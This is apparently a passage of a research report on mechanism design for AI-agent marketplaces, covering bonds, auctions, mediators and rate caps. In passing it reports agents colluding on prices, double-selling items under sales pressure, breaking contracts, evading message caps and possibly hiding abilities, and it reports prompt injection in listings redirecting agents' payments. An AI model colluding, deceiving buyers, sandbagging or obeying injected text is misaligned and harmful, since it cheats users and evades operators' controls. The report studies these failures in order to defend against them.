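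Such schemes are not yet common. The *ERC-8004* standard includes a registry where validators with money at stake could re-run an agent's work, but it leaves penalties to other systems. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of that registry on a main network by mid-May 2026. Escrow is slightly further along. The docs.rs documentation for *erc8183 0.5.0* lists a contract on the main network of the Monad blockchain. But a post in the *ERC-8183* thread says that one evaluation service for ERC-8183 was still on a test network and required no stakes.

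Disputes over physical goods usually need people to examine the evidence. For high-value agreements, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and the cancellation period in advance, but notes that this process works only at human speed. An agent could complete thousands of further trades before the first ruling. Hearings are also expensive. If a hearing costs $50 and 2% of trades lead to one, hearings cost an average of $1 per trade, a fifth of the honest seller's profit.

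For claims that buyers can't check even after the purchase, such as "organic" cotton, the operator could send random samples to a laboratory. If it tested one sale in 50 and the test was always accurate, p would be 0.02, and a newcomer in the running example would need a bond of more than $750.

### Sellers with little money

Bonds are hardest on honest newcomers. A new phone seller gets its $150 deposit back, but can't use the money until then. If capital costs the seller 10% a year, locking up $150 for two weeks costs about 58 cents. If the operator holds the bond for six months, in case the battery fails, the cost rises to $7.50, which is more than the $5 profit on the sale.

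The experiment by Lei and colleagues illustrates how this limits small sellers. Each seller had $18 a round, enough to make four high-quality products and earn $16. If deposits had to come out of the same budget, each staked product would tie up $12, so the seller could offer only one. Even if it spent the remaining $6 on cheap products and sold them honestly, it would earn $7 in total, less than the $9 it could earn by making nine cheap products and describing them truthfully.

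Gatta and colleagues include the cost of locking up a stake in their model of agents that might steal from customers. In their main numerical example, an agent at the highest volume that cares only about the present will steal unless its stake is at least 59% of the money it handles. If locking up each dollar costs the agent 5 cents, the minimum rises to 62%, and this cost takes up about half of what it earns honestly. An agent that values future business needs a smaller stake. They suggest that the marketplace could invest the deposits and pay the agents a return.

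An insurer could put up the bond instead. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard under which an agent's fee stays in escrow until the job passes evaluation. If the job involves handling the customer's money, the agent also posts collateral, and the customer can buy cover from an underwriter. The paper compares this to construction, where an insurer or surety company guarantees that a contractor will finish a project.

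Insurance makes bonds affordable, but it can also remove the deterrent. If the insurer pays the $150 and the seller loses nothing, cheating is as profitable as it would be without a bond. To prevent this, the insurer has to recover the money from the seller, raise the seller's premium or refuse to cover the seller again. Pooled bonds can also weaken the deterrent. If ten sellers each contribute $15 to a shared bond, a cheat loses only its own $15 unless the others expel it or make it repay them. Because the honest members lose their contributions too, they have a reason to check whom they admit, which may be easier in a small trade association than among thousands of anonymous agents.

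Operators could also let newcomers build up a bond from their earnings. Holding back $3 a trade would produce $150 after 50 trades. Until then the bond would be too small to deter cheating, so operators would have to limit what newcomers could sell.

Reducing the bond as a seller's record improves makes sense if the record is worth more each year. In the running example, a seller whose record is worth more than $150 needs no bond. But if misled buyers complain less about trusted sellers, as Yang and colleagues assume, the record has to be worth more. With their factor of 4.6, p would fall from 0.1 to 0.022, and the record would have to be worth about $690 before the operator could safely return the bond. An operator could measure the true factor by inspecting a random sample of its trusted sellers' goods.

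## Trading rules that make honesty the better strategy

Identity checks, ratings and bonds mostly make the consequences of cheating worse without reducing the gain from it. Changing how a trade works can reduce the gain itself. If the rules bring that gain down to zero, agents have no incentive to cheat, even when nobody can catch or punish them.

Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that uses participants' actions, such as bids, to determine who gets what and who pays. The designer can't see what each participant wants or knows, and so looks for rules under which each does best by revealing it truthfully. These rules are called incentive compatible. In the strongest case, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the other participants do.

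### A second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three buyers' agents bid for a refurbished phone that is worth $230, $210 and $180 to their users. If all three bid truthfully, the first agent wins and pays $210, which is $20 less than the phone is worth to its user.

A false bid would not have helped the agent. If it had bid $220, it would still have won and paid $210. If it had bid $200, it would have lost the phone and the $20 gain. A bid of $250 would also have changed nothing, but if a rival had bid $240, the agent would have paid $240 for a phone worth $230 to it. This is because the price a bidder pays never depends on its own bid, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. If winners paid their own bids, the agent would want to bid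 just over $210 and would have to guess what its rivals planned to bid.

Under these rules, an agent that misstates what a trade is worth to it earns less, so deployers who copy the top earners will copy truthful bidders.

However, according to *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the guarantee holds for agents that care only about the immediate transaction. An agent that buys from the same seller every week might pay more later if it bids $230 now, because the seller could set a minimum price of $225 next time.

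Language models also don't always find the best strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions for items worth up to $49, using four older models. All four bid too low on average, by between 50 cents for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Google's Gemma 3. Their most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids.

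A simpler format helped. When the price rose step by step and each agent only had to decide whether to stay in or drop out, the average shortfall was between 10 cents and $1.20. Explaining that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, cut the average error in sealed bids from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their opponents increased the error. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and more capable ones already bid close to truthfully. Simple formats therefore matter most in marketplaces where many deployers use cheap models.

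### What no bargaining rule can achieve

Most trades in an agent marketplace have one buyer and one seller, and each has a limit it would rather hide. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rule for two such parties can always meet four conditions:

- Every worthwhile trade takes place.
- Both sides do best by telling the truth.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
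- Nobody outside the trade has to subsidise it.

The theorem assumes that the two valuations are private and independent, and that their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

The second-price idea can be extended to both sides, but the operator then has to subsidize the trade. Suppose the buyer pays the lowest price the seller says it would accept, and the seller receives the highest price the buyer says it would pay. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But if the phone is worth $230 to the buyer and $180 to the seller, the buyer pays $180, the seller receives $230, and the operator has to cover the $50 difference, which is the entire gain from the trade.

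An operator can avoid the subsidy by giving up a few trades. Aldridge describes a method that McAfee published in 1992 for markets with many buyers and sellers. When necessary, it cancels the least valuable trade and uses that buyer's and seller's bids to set the prices for everyone else. Suppose three buyers would pay up to $230, $210 and $195, and three sellers would accept $150, $170 and $190. The method cancels the trade between the $195 buyer and the $190 seller. The remaining buyers pay $195 each, the remaining sellers receive $190 each, and the operator keeps $10. The market loses $5 of a possible $125 in gains from trade.

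The theorem still applies when agents are allowed to bluff. A buyer who would pay up to $200 may offer $170, a seller who would accept $190 may hold out for $220, and they may miss a deal that would have benefited both.

In practice the losses can be small. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment in which programs bid at random, barred only from loss-making trades, and captured nearly as much of the available gains as human traders did, mostly because of the market's rules.

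### Lies that don't appear in the bids

Proofs about truthful bidding concern only what agents reveal about their own valuations. Much of the misconduct that worries marketplace operators happens elsewhere.

Suppose the seller in the auction above describes a worn battery as new, and the wear makes the phone worth $40 less to every bidder. All three agents bid honestly, but they rely on the false description, so the winner pays $210 for a phone worth $190 to it. The seller makes $40 more than it would have from an honest listing. This is the problem of hidden information, which Lei and colleagues also simulated.

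*LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a way of paying sellers that encourages honesty in a marketplace for specialised language models. In one of the designs it compares, sellers are paid under a rule like a second-price auction's, and misdescribing a model carries no direct penalty. In the proposed design, the platform also tests each model and adjusts the seller's payment according to how closely the seller's claim matches the result. The adjustment uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which sellers earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

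A phone marketplace could do the same by measuring batteries. If it tests every phone, the deduction just has to exceed the $15 gain from a lie. If it tests only a sample, the deduction has to be as large as a bond would be.

Tests are better at catching agents that overstate their abilities than agents that understate them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory on the premise that an AI agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. For example, a translation agent that knows no Japanese will fail a test of Japanese, but a fluent one could fail on purpose, perhaps to win a longer deadline.

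The seller can also defeat the auction with a false identity, by opening a second account and bidding $225 for its own phone, so that the winner pays $225 instead of $210. Buyers can cheat by colluding. If the $210 agent agrees to stay out, the $230 agent pays only $180, and the two have $30 to share. Side deals of this general kind have already happened in simulation, where *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes AI agents agreeing on price floors and taking turns.

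### How a mediator removes the temptation

Once two agents have agreed terms, each may still gain by taking the other's goods and sending nothing back. Suppose both get 2 points if they deliver and 1 point if they both keep their goods. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, keeping the goods earns one point more than delivering them. Two self-interested agents therefore both keep their goods and get 1 point each instead of 2.

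A mediator is a trusted program that acts for the parties who choose to use it, under published rules. It changes the game as follows:

1. The mediator announces its rule. If both agents delegate to it, it delivers both sides' goods. If only one delegates, it keeps that agent's goods.
2. Each agent chooses to deliver, keep or delegate, without seeing the other's choice.
3. The mediator applies the rule.

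The table gives one agent's points for each combination.

| Its own choice | Other agent delegates | Other agent delivers | Other agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Deliver | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both agents delegate, neither can do better by switching, so using the mediator is an equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than keeping. In the deterrence condition, g was 1 point without the mediator, but it is minus 1 against an agent that delegates, so honesty is the better strategy even if p and S are zero.

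The mediator makes cooperation a rational choice but doesn't guarantee it, because both agents keeping their goods is still an equilibrium. An agent that expects the other to keep its goods gets 1 point whether or not it delegates to the mediator.

The payoffs come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six AI models in this game and three similar ones. On a scale where 0 means that everybody cheats and 1 that everybody cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games. The average was 0.32 when agents could see their partners' past conduct, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 0.70 with mediation. It was highest, at 0.80, under contracts in which agents paid each other to cooperate.

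The researchers then simulated selection pressure by letting the higher-scoring models make up a growing share of the population. Without any mechanism, the average fell to 0.02 as the one model that sometimes cooperated died out, while with mediation it rose to 1.00. This is some of the best evidence that rules can reverse the direction of selection, although the simulation only changed how common each model was and did not include new models trained to exploit the mediator.

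Weaker models often did not use the mediator at all. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also warns that agents might use such mechanisms to cooperate at other people's expense. A mediator that lets two sellers trust each other to deliver goods could also let them trust each other to keep prices high.

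### Eight sets of rules in one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mediation in a more complicated market that ran for 200 rounds. All 18 agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, and there were three goods, each made by six of the agents. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed, but it gained nothing from consuming its own good. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods therefore gained 4 points overall.

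Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours. A fifth of any leftover stock spoiled every round, which discouraged hoarding. On receiving an offer, an agent could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing. Agents were instructed to maximise their own points and told that they had no obligation to cooperate. They could send private and public messages, and they had a record of each partner's past behaviour.

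Four disruptive agents, programmed never to deliver, joined after round 50. Four more joined after round 100 and eight after round 150, bringing the number of disruptive agents to 16 out of 34. Ng and Shen ran the market with messages alone and with seven additional sets of rules. The table shows the average points gained by honest agents.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
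|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a program completes the trade if both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents can drop partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance: an automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts: a 6-point penalty for breaking a signed agreement | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation: a public score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
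| Court: a victim pays 1 point to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment: an agent pays 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation produced 29% more than messages alone. It was already ahead before any disruptive agents joined, so its advantage did not come only from blocking them. Agents sent 58% of their trades through the mediator, and none of the remaining trades ended in cheating. Ng and Shen think the option of mediation deterred cheating even in direct trades. Agents may also have used the mediator with partners they doubted and traded directly with those they had learned to trust. The instructions encouraged this by calling delegation the strongest tool against cheating and recommending it for partners with a bad record. Agents without that advice might use a mediator less.

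Four of the seven additions did worse than having no extra rules. With contracts, agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with messages alone, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Contracts had done best in CoopEval, where agents voted on one contract for a simple game instead of having to propose, review and sign one for each trade.

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of private punishment to free-riding, since each agent would rather let another pay to punish a cheat. Free-riding can't be the whole explanation. If agents had just ignored the option to punish, they should have done about as well as agents that had only messages. Instead, the agents with the option were far behind in the first 50 rounds, when there were no disruptive agents to punish. Honest agents may have been punishing each other. The gap may also have been chance, because the researchers ran each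 set of rules only once.

An operator that cares about equality might prefer governance to mediation. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gains the same, was 0.07 under governance and 0.22 under mediation, but the average gain was 17% lower under governance.

The researchers then tried to break the market that used mediation. They replaced the programmed cheats with agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, and wrote six successive versions of the instructions to make these agents more damaging. With the strongest version, the agents spread suspicion between honest partners and flooded them with bad-faith offers. This cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%, to 1,350. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than before, but they still gained on average in every round, and the market did not collapse.

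The 13.3% figure is relative to a market that already contained the programmed cheats, and it also comes from single runs. The first version of the attack apparently raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the attackers acted as extra trading partners, but a change that large may also mean that results vary a lot between runs. They did not test the strongest attack against the other rules, so it is unclear whether mediation resists it better.

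It is also uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere. Every agent ran on the same model, and agents running on different models might not settle on the mediator so readily. The goods had no hidden defects, so the mediator had to prevent only non-delivery. Like escrow, it would do little about a hidden defect such as a worn battery. The agents also chose the mediator's rules by vote before the disruptive agents arrived. In an open marketplace, a cheat with enough accounts could try to vote in weaker rules.

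### Steering the choice of agents

A mediator can also intervene before any trade, when people choose which agents to use. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, treats this choice as a game. In its example, two parties bargain through AI agents. Each does better with a cheap model than an expensive one, whatever the other chooses, and one also gains by using a tool that looks up market prices. These choices give them a combined payoff of 7.80. Both would be better off if they used the expensive models without the tool, for a combined 8.14.

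If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but their combined payoff rises to 8.47. The party that loses the tool gets 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of 13 real models bargaining with each other. Restricting both parties to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%. The platform also had to exclude one outdated Gemini model, because otherwise both parties might choose it and do worse than with no restriction.

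Recommendations did better. If the platform suggested a pair of models and gave the parties vouchers when both followed the suggestion, their combined payoff would rise by 29.6%, and the vouchers would cost about a third of that gain. These figures are calculated from past averages, not from running such a scheme. They also count only the two parties' payoffs, which could rise even if their agents deceived everybody else. To discourage ruthlessness, a platform would have to count other people's losses too. A platform that sells its own models might also recommend those regardless of the payoffs.

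### Proof of conduct and proof of value

Even an honest agent may need to prove its honesty before the other side will trade. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that the right kind of proof depends on what the two sides disagree about.

Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer's agent are negotiating over a phone, and both follow the rule that the buyer should keep 20% of the phone's value to the buyer. The seller's agent estimates that value at $250 and asks for $200. The buyer's agent estimates it at $230 and will pay no more than $184. They can't agree, even though neither has lied. Even if the seller supplied a cryptographic proof that its software followed the rule exactly, the buyer would still refuse, because they disagree about the value.

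Evidence for the $250 estimate, such as recent prices of similar phones, might help. If the buyer instead suspects that the seller ignores its own rule and charges whatever it can get, proof that the software followed the rule will resolve that doubt, but price data won't. Neither kind of evidence can establish what the phone is worth to the buyer.

The right proof can also make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller that can't prove its restraint charges as much as it can, and the buyer responds by demanding a larger share of the value. When the seller can prove its restraint, it commits to lower prices and the buyer demands a smaller share. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. The paper is purely theoretical, and the results depend on the numbers chosen.

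When sellers decide how much proof to offer, they may offer too little, because they pay for it while buyers save the cost of checking. They may also offer too much if it mainly serves to justify higher prices. In Xie's model, the hope of repeat business restrains sellers only if they can't start again under a new identity, and ratings have the same limitation.

A cryptographic proof could likewise show that a mediator followed its published rule, but not that the rule was good or that the courier's report of a delivery was true. An operator paid for each completed trade has a reason to choose a rule that favours doubtful trades, just as an escrow evaluator paid for each approval has a reason to approve them.

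## Limits on speed, volume and growth

An agent can obey every rule on bidding and delivery and still win business because it answers first, contacts the most buyers or runs the most copies. If these advantages earn more than a better product would, deployers will invest in speed and volume. Speed also makes dishonesty more profitable, because a fast seller can complete hundreds of bad trades before anyone detects the first one. Most limits on speed, volume and size restrict how often an agent can profit from lying before it is penalized, though they do not change the gain from a single lie.

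### A market where the first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents to order Mexican food or hire contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

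A purchase that met all of the customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If a plate of flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who bought it at that price gained $11, or lost $11 if the restaurant didn't have the live music they required.

When the market gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. The agents did worse with an ordinary search engine, but most commercial models still beat a buyer that picked the cheapest business with the right menu.

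Agents gave far too much weight to which offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, while acceptance rates for the second and third offers were often only 0–7%. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10 to 30 times advantage for speed over quality. The range does not fit every model. GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took the first offer in every trial. A business's place in the search results hardly affected the stronger models' choices.

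That test of search results used three identical businesses. If the offers in the speed test were also equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one, and the result doesn't show how much quality an agent would give up for speed.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a bad offer more likely to arrive first.

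Businesses in the experiment could put five kinds of manipulation in their descriptions: fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and a mild and a strong form of prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the AI model. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and invented reviews also misled the small models.

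These are 2025 models, but newer ones still give too much weight to what they see first. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on searches in which one document supported the right answer and another the wrong one. Swapping the two on the results page shifted the choices of nine models by between 8 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one. When the document supporting the wrong answer was listed first, Claude Opus 5 adopted that answer in none of the 58 trials where it also opened the document supporting the right one, and in 43% of the trials where it did not. This suggests that agents go wrong mainly by stopping too early, although the test did not involve shopping.

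### Running more copies

A buyer can use volume in place of a better offer. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer that needs one item and can send copies of its agent to bargain with many sellers at once. Suppose a phone is worth $230 to the buyer, the buyer offers $190, and each seller has a 30% chance of accepting. The first copy brings an expected gain of 0.3 × $40, or $12. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 70% of that, or $8.40. With m copies already running, one more adds

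12 × 0.7^m − c

where c is the cost of a copy. If c is one cent, the buyer should run 20 copies. On average six sellers will then accept, and the buyer will let five of them down. Xu and Zhu's full model includes a cost to the buyer for each surplus acceptance, which reduces the number of copies. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions on sellers' prices, a buyer with more copies should offer each seller the same or less. Sellers therefore get more messages and worse offers.

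Sales targets and deadlines can lead sellers' agents to promise one item to several buyers. *BazaarBench* (2026) tested five models in simulated consumer marketplaces, with and without these pressures. Under pressure, the agents agreed 1,921 deals, up from 1,457, and made 107 attempts to promise the same item more than once, up from 71. All five models made more of these attempts, although nobody had asked them to break the rules. Some of the increase reflects the extra deals, but attempts rose by about half while deals rose by about a third. An operator that ranks sellers by response time or sales may create the same pressure.

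### Caps on messages and trades

Companies that sell access to AI models already cap requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists limits that Anthropic and OpenAI set for each customer organisation. OpenAI's include limits on requests per minute and per day, and it refuses further requests once a customer exceeds any one limit. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. A marketplace operator could therefore stop mass messaging with a cap that few human shoppers would reach.

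A message cap also stops an honest buyer's agent from searching thoroughly. Agents can evade it by putting ten offers in one message, or by switching to another channel, as the Qwen agent did with its invoices. They can also use extra accounts, so the cap has to apply to the deployer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes giving anonymous agents a limited free allowance and authenticated agents whatever access their users have.

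Giving agents information can sometimes replace a cap. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies freight markets in which AI agents choose carriers, and includes carriers' capacity in the agents' prompts to reduce congestion.

Caps on trades are more useful against fraud. Suppose the operator detects every fraud but takes two days, and the seller then loses $150: a $50 bond and the $100 it costs to start again under a new name. Until it is caught, the seller gains $15 on each dishonest trade. If it makes n trades a day, cheating gains it nothing as long as

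n × 2 × $15 ≤ $150

The operator should therefore limit the seller to five trades a day, or four if it wants honesty to be strictly better than cheating. In general, the highest safe cap is S / (g × T), where T is the number of days until detection. The table shows how much the cap depends on T.

| Total penalty | Fraud found after one hour | After two days | After ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 240 trades a day | 5 | 1 |
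| $300 | 480 | 10 | 2 |
| $600 | 960 | 20 | 4 |

If the daily allowance resets at midnight, a seller can use three days' allowances within 48 hours, making 15 trades and gaining $225. A cap of ten unchecked trades at any one time is safer. The operator should also limit the value of these trades, or a seller could switch from $200 phones to $2,000 laptops.

The cap can rise with the bond, by one trade a day for each extra $30. An honest seller with enough customers for 20 trades a day loses $75 of daily profit under a cap of five. It can raise the cap to 20 by adding $450 to its bond, which costs about 12 cents a day at 10% annual interest. A seller without $450 could build up its bond by leaving $3 from each trade with the operator. If it always trades at its cap, the cap grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week.

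A good record can also raise the cap, but only by as much as the seller would lose if that record were ruined. If the value of the seller's name rises from $100 to $250, the cap rises from five to ten.

A cap on trades does nothing to deter cheating if the seller's only loss is future business. Suppose a seller makes n trades a day, and a ban would deprive it of H days of honest trade. It gains $15 × n × 2 by cheating for two days and loses $5 × n × H from the ban. Both amounts are proportional to n, so honesty is more profitable if H is more than six, whatever the cap. A cap helps only when part of the penalty, such as a bond, does not shrink with the number of trades.

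### Charging for messages

A charge lets deployers decide which messages are worth sending. If each copy of the phone buyer's agent costs $1 instead of one cent, the buyer runs seven copies instead of 20 and lets down about one seller instead of five. Its chance of getting a phone at that price falls from almost 100% to 92%. Xu and Zhu expect buyers in this position to make up for having fewer negotiators by offering more, which also helps sellers.

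The charge should ideally match the burden on others. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the price of a computing job can include the delay it causes for other users. The technology for small charges exists. With x402, a payment protocol that Aldridge describes, a server responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays and resends the request.

Running costs already restrain some agents. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, an always-on agent tool, under its flat-rate subscriptions and began charging for it by use, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers avoids these charges.

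Charging for messages reduces volume, but it can hurt honest sellers more than dishonest ones. At one cent a message, a seller that makes $5 a trade breaks even with one sale per 500 messages. A seller that makes $20 a trade by lying needs only one sale per 2,000, so the honest seller has to give up bulk messaging first. If the operator keeps the fees, it also has a reason to tolerate spam.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes making agents spend computation on solving a text puzzle that the website can create and check with little computation of its own. The website can adjust the difficulty so that agents on small models can still get through. But a puzzle that an honest agent on a small model can solve will cost a well-funded deployer very little.

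### Collecting offers in batches

Financial markets had a speed problem long before AI agents. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed that continuous trading rewards speed for its own sake, an argument Aldridge summarises. When news changes the value of a share, existing offers are out of date, and the fastest trader can accept one before its owner withdraws it. Each firm has to buy faster equipment to protect itself, and investors end up paying for it. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders over a short interval and clearing them together at one price, so that traders gain nothing by arriving slightly earlier.

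When a buyer's agent asks sellers for offers on a phone, the marketplace operator could hold the offers for ten minutes and then deliver them all together. A seller that took nine minutes to prepare a good offer would have the same chance as one that answered in a second. The operator should also shuffle the offers, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards whatever came first. A uniform delay, like the 350 microseconds that the US stock exchange IEX adds to incoming orders, wouldn't help, because the fastest seller's offer would still arrive first.

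The evidence for batching offers is indirect. The experiment with documents suggests that order matters less when agents have everything at once, but it did not involve competing sellers. Rerunning Magentic Marketplace with batched offers would be a better test. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures what booking agents prefer, already requires a model to pass a test of order effects before it draws conclusions about the model's preferences.

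Batching delays trade, and prices can't respond to news between batches. When Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced, according to research that Aldridge cites. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. A ten-minute delay may matter to someone booking a hotel room for tonight, though it matters little in the sale of a used phone.

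Large batches could bring back the problem of too much choice. The operator would then have to shortlist offers, which would give it power over who makes a sale. Sellers can evade batching by filling the batch with near-identical offers from several accounts, or by inviting the buyer to close a deal elsewhere. A batch market may just copy prices from a faster one. When the European Union's markets regulator reviewed periodic auctions of shares, it found that 99.9% of orders were tied to prices set elsewhere.

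### Waiting periods and trading halts

A waiting period keeps a deal provisional for, say, an hour. During that time, the buyer's agent can switch to a better offer and its user can object. Users might often want to object, because their agents can misjudge their preferences. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents that had chatted with their users for five minutes ranked pairs of books in the same order as the user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

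The drawback is again delay. Vaccari (2026) notes in *Market tallies* that sellers can reveal the quality of their goods by their willingness to wait, but that some valuable trades happen late or not at all. Buyers can also abuse the right to cancel by reserving ten phones and keeping one. A small deposit on each reservation would discourage that.

Holding the payment in escrow is often better than delaying the trade. If the operator finds every fraud within two days, a two-day hold makes a cap on trades unnecessary and costs an honest seller only about 11 cents on a $200 sale. As with bonds, holding the money long enough to catch defects that take months to appear costs too much.

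A trading halt stops everyone when prices or volumes move too far, too fast. The usual example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed suddenly while automated traders were active. *Virtual Agent Economies* attributes the crash to trading algorithms, but Aldridge cites research that found high-frequency traders amplified the fall without starting it. Either way, a pause gives people time to find the fault and withdraw bad orders.

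Halts also stop honest trade, and agents can avoid them by moving to another marketplace. An agent that sees a halt coming has a reason to sell before it starts, which may speed up the fall in prices. A ruthless agent could cause a halt to interrupt a rival's sales. Steady fraud that never disturbs prices won't trigger a halt.

### Growth by service and growth by control

A seller may grow because customers like what it sells. It may also grow by opening more accounts, buying more computing power than its rivals, using its capital to sell at a loss until they leave, or controlling something they need. Models in the vending tests tried to gain this kind of control by offering rivals cheap stock in return for control over prices. An operator can ask whether the seller would keep its share if buyers and rivals had alternatives. A phone seller with unusually good batteries probably would, but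 one that had bought up all the replacement batteries would not.

A cap on market share ignores how a seller grew. If no deployer may make more than 20% of a month's phone sales, and the best seller reaches that level on the 25th, buyers have to settle for their second choice until the month ends. The seller can also evade the cap by splitting into several companies. It might be better for the operator to examine how a seller grew once it reaches 20%. Whether a dominant seller has abused its position is a matter for competition law.

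A cap on a deployer's total messages and trades is harder to get around than a cap on the number of agent copies it runs. Copy caps are easy to state, but they limit the wrong thing, because one fast copy can do the work of a hundred slow ones.

In the selection equation from the first section, limits on growth reduce k, the speed at which profitable behaviour spreads, but they don't change the sign of g − pS, which determines whether ruthlessness spreads at all. With the earlier numbers, halving k would give investigators 92 weeks instead of 46 before ruthless agents made up half the market, but the ruthless share would still keep growing after that. A limit on copies also doesn't stop rivals from imitating a tactic, or developers from training new models to use it.

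*RATION* (2026) uses a language model to turn a user's request into limits on what an agent can buy, both per action and in total. A request to "buy up to three phones for at most $200 each" would become a $200 limit per purchase and a maximum of three purchases. Without the limit on the total, an agent could buy a thousand phones at $200 each. Because the system adds no restriction that the user has not stated, it protects users from their own agents' mistakes but does not protect rivals from a deployer that wants its agent to buy up the market. The marketplace operator would have to set a limit to prevent that.

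### Separating the agent economy from the human one

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests controlling how freely the agent economy connects to the human one, which it calls permeability. If agents can spend ordinary money anywhere, a crash or fraud among them spreads directly to people. A sealed economy would be safe but useless, so the paper proposes a limited connection, such as a separate currency for agents with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money.

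If agents traded computing time in credits, people could review any conversion of more than $1,000 a day into dollars. A fraudster that earned $50,000 in credits in an hour would then need 50 days to cash out without a review, and the operator could freeze the balance in the meantime. Honest firms would face the same delay. Agents could get around the controls by selling credits privately for dollars or trading them for goods. A marketplace for phones would also be hard to separate from the human economy, because phones are physical goods.

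The paper also proposes giving every user the same starting amount of agent currency, so that agents have equal budgets when they bid for shared resources such as computing power. Personhood credentials would prevent people from collecting several budgets. Better agents would still bid more skilfully, and people without agents would need some other way to take part.

This proposal has not yet been tested. It also needs cooperation, because permeability depends on everyone's combined choices. If one marketplace requires credits and a competitor accepts dollars, agents may move to the competitor.

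### Whether caps protect incumbents

Limits can protect large sellers from competition. An established seller with a long record and a $15,000 bond might be allowed 500 trades a day, while a newcomer with a better phone to sell is allowed five. The newcomer then can't grow quickly enough to threaten larger sellers, and buyers lose the benefits of competition. Even among sellers of the same age, a cap reduces the most efficient seller's sales the most.

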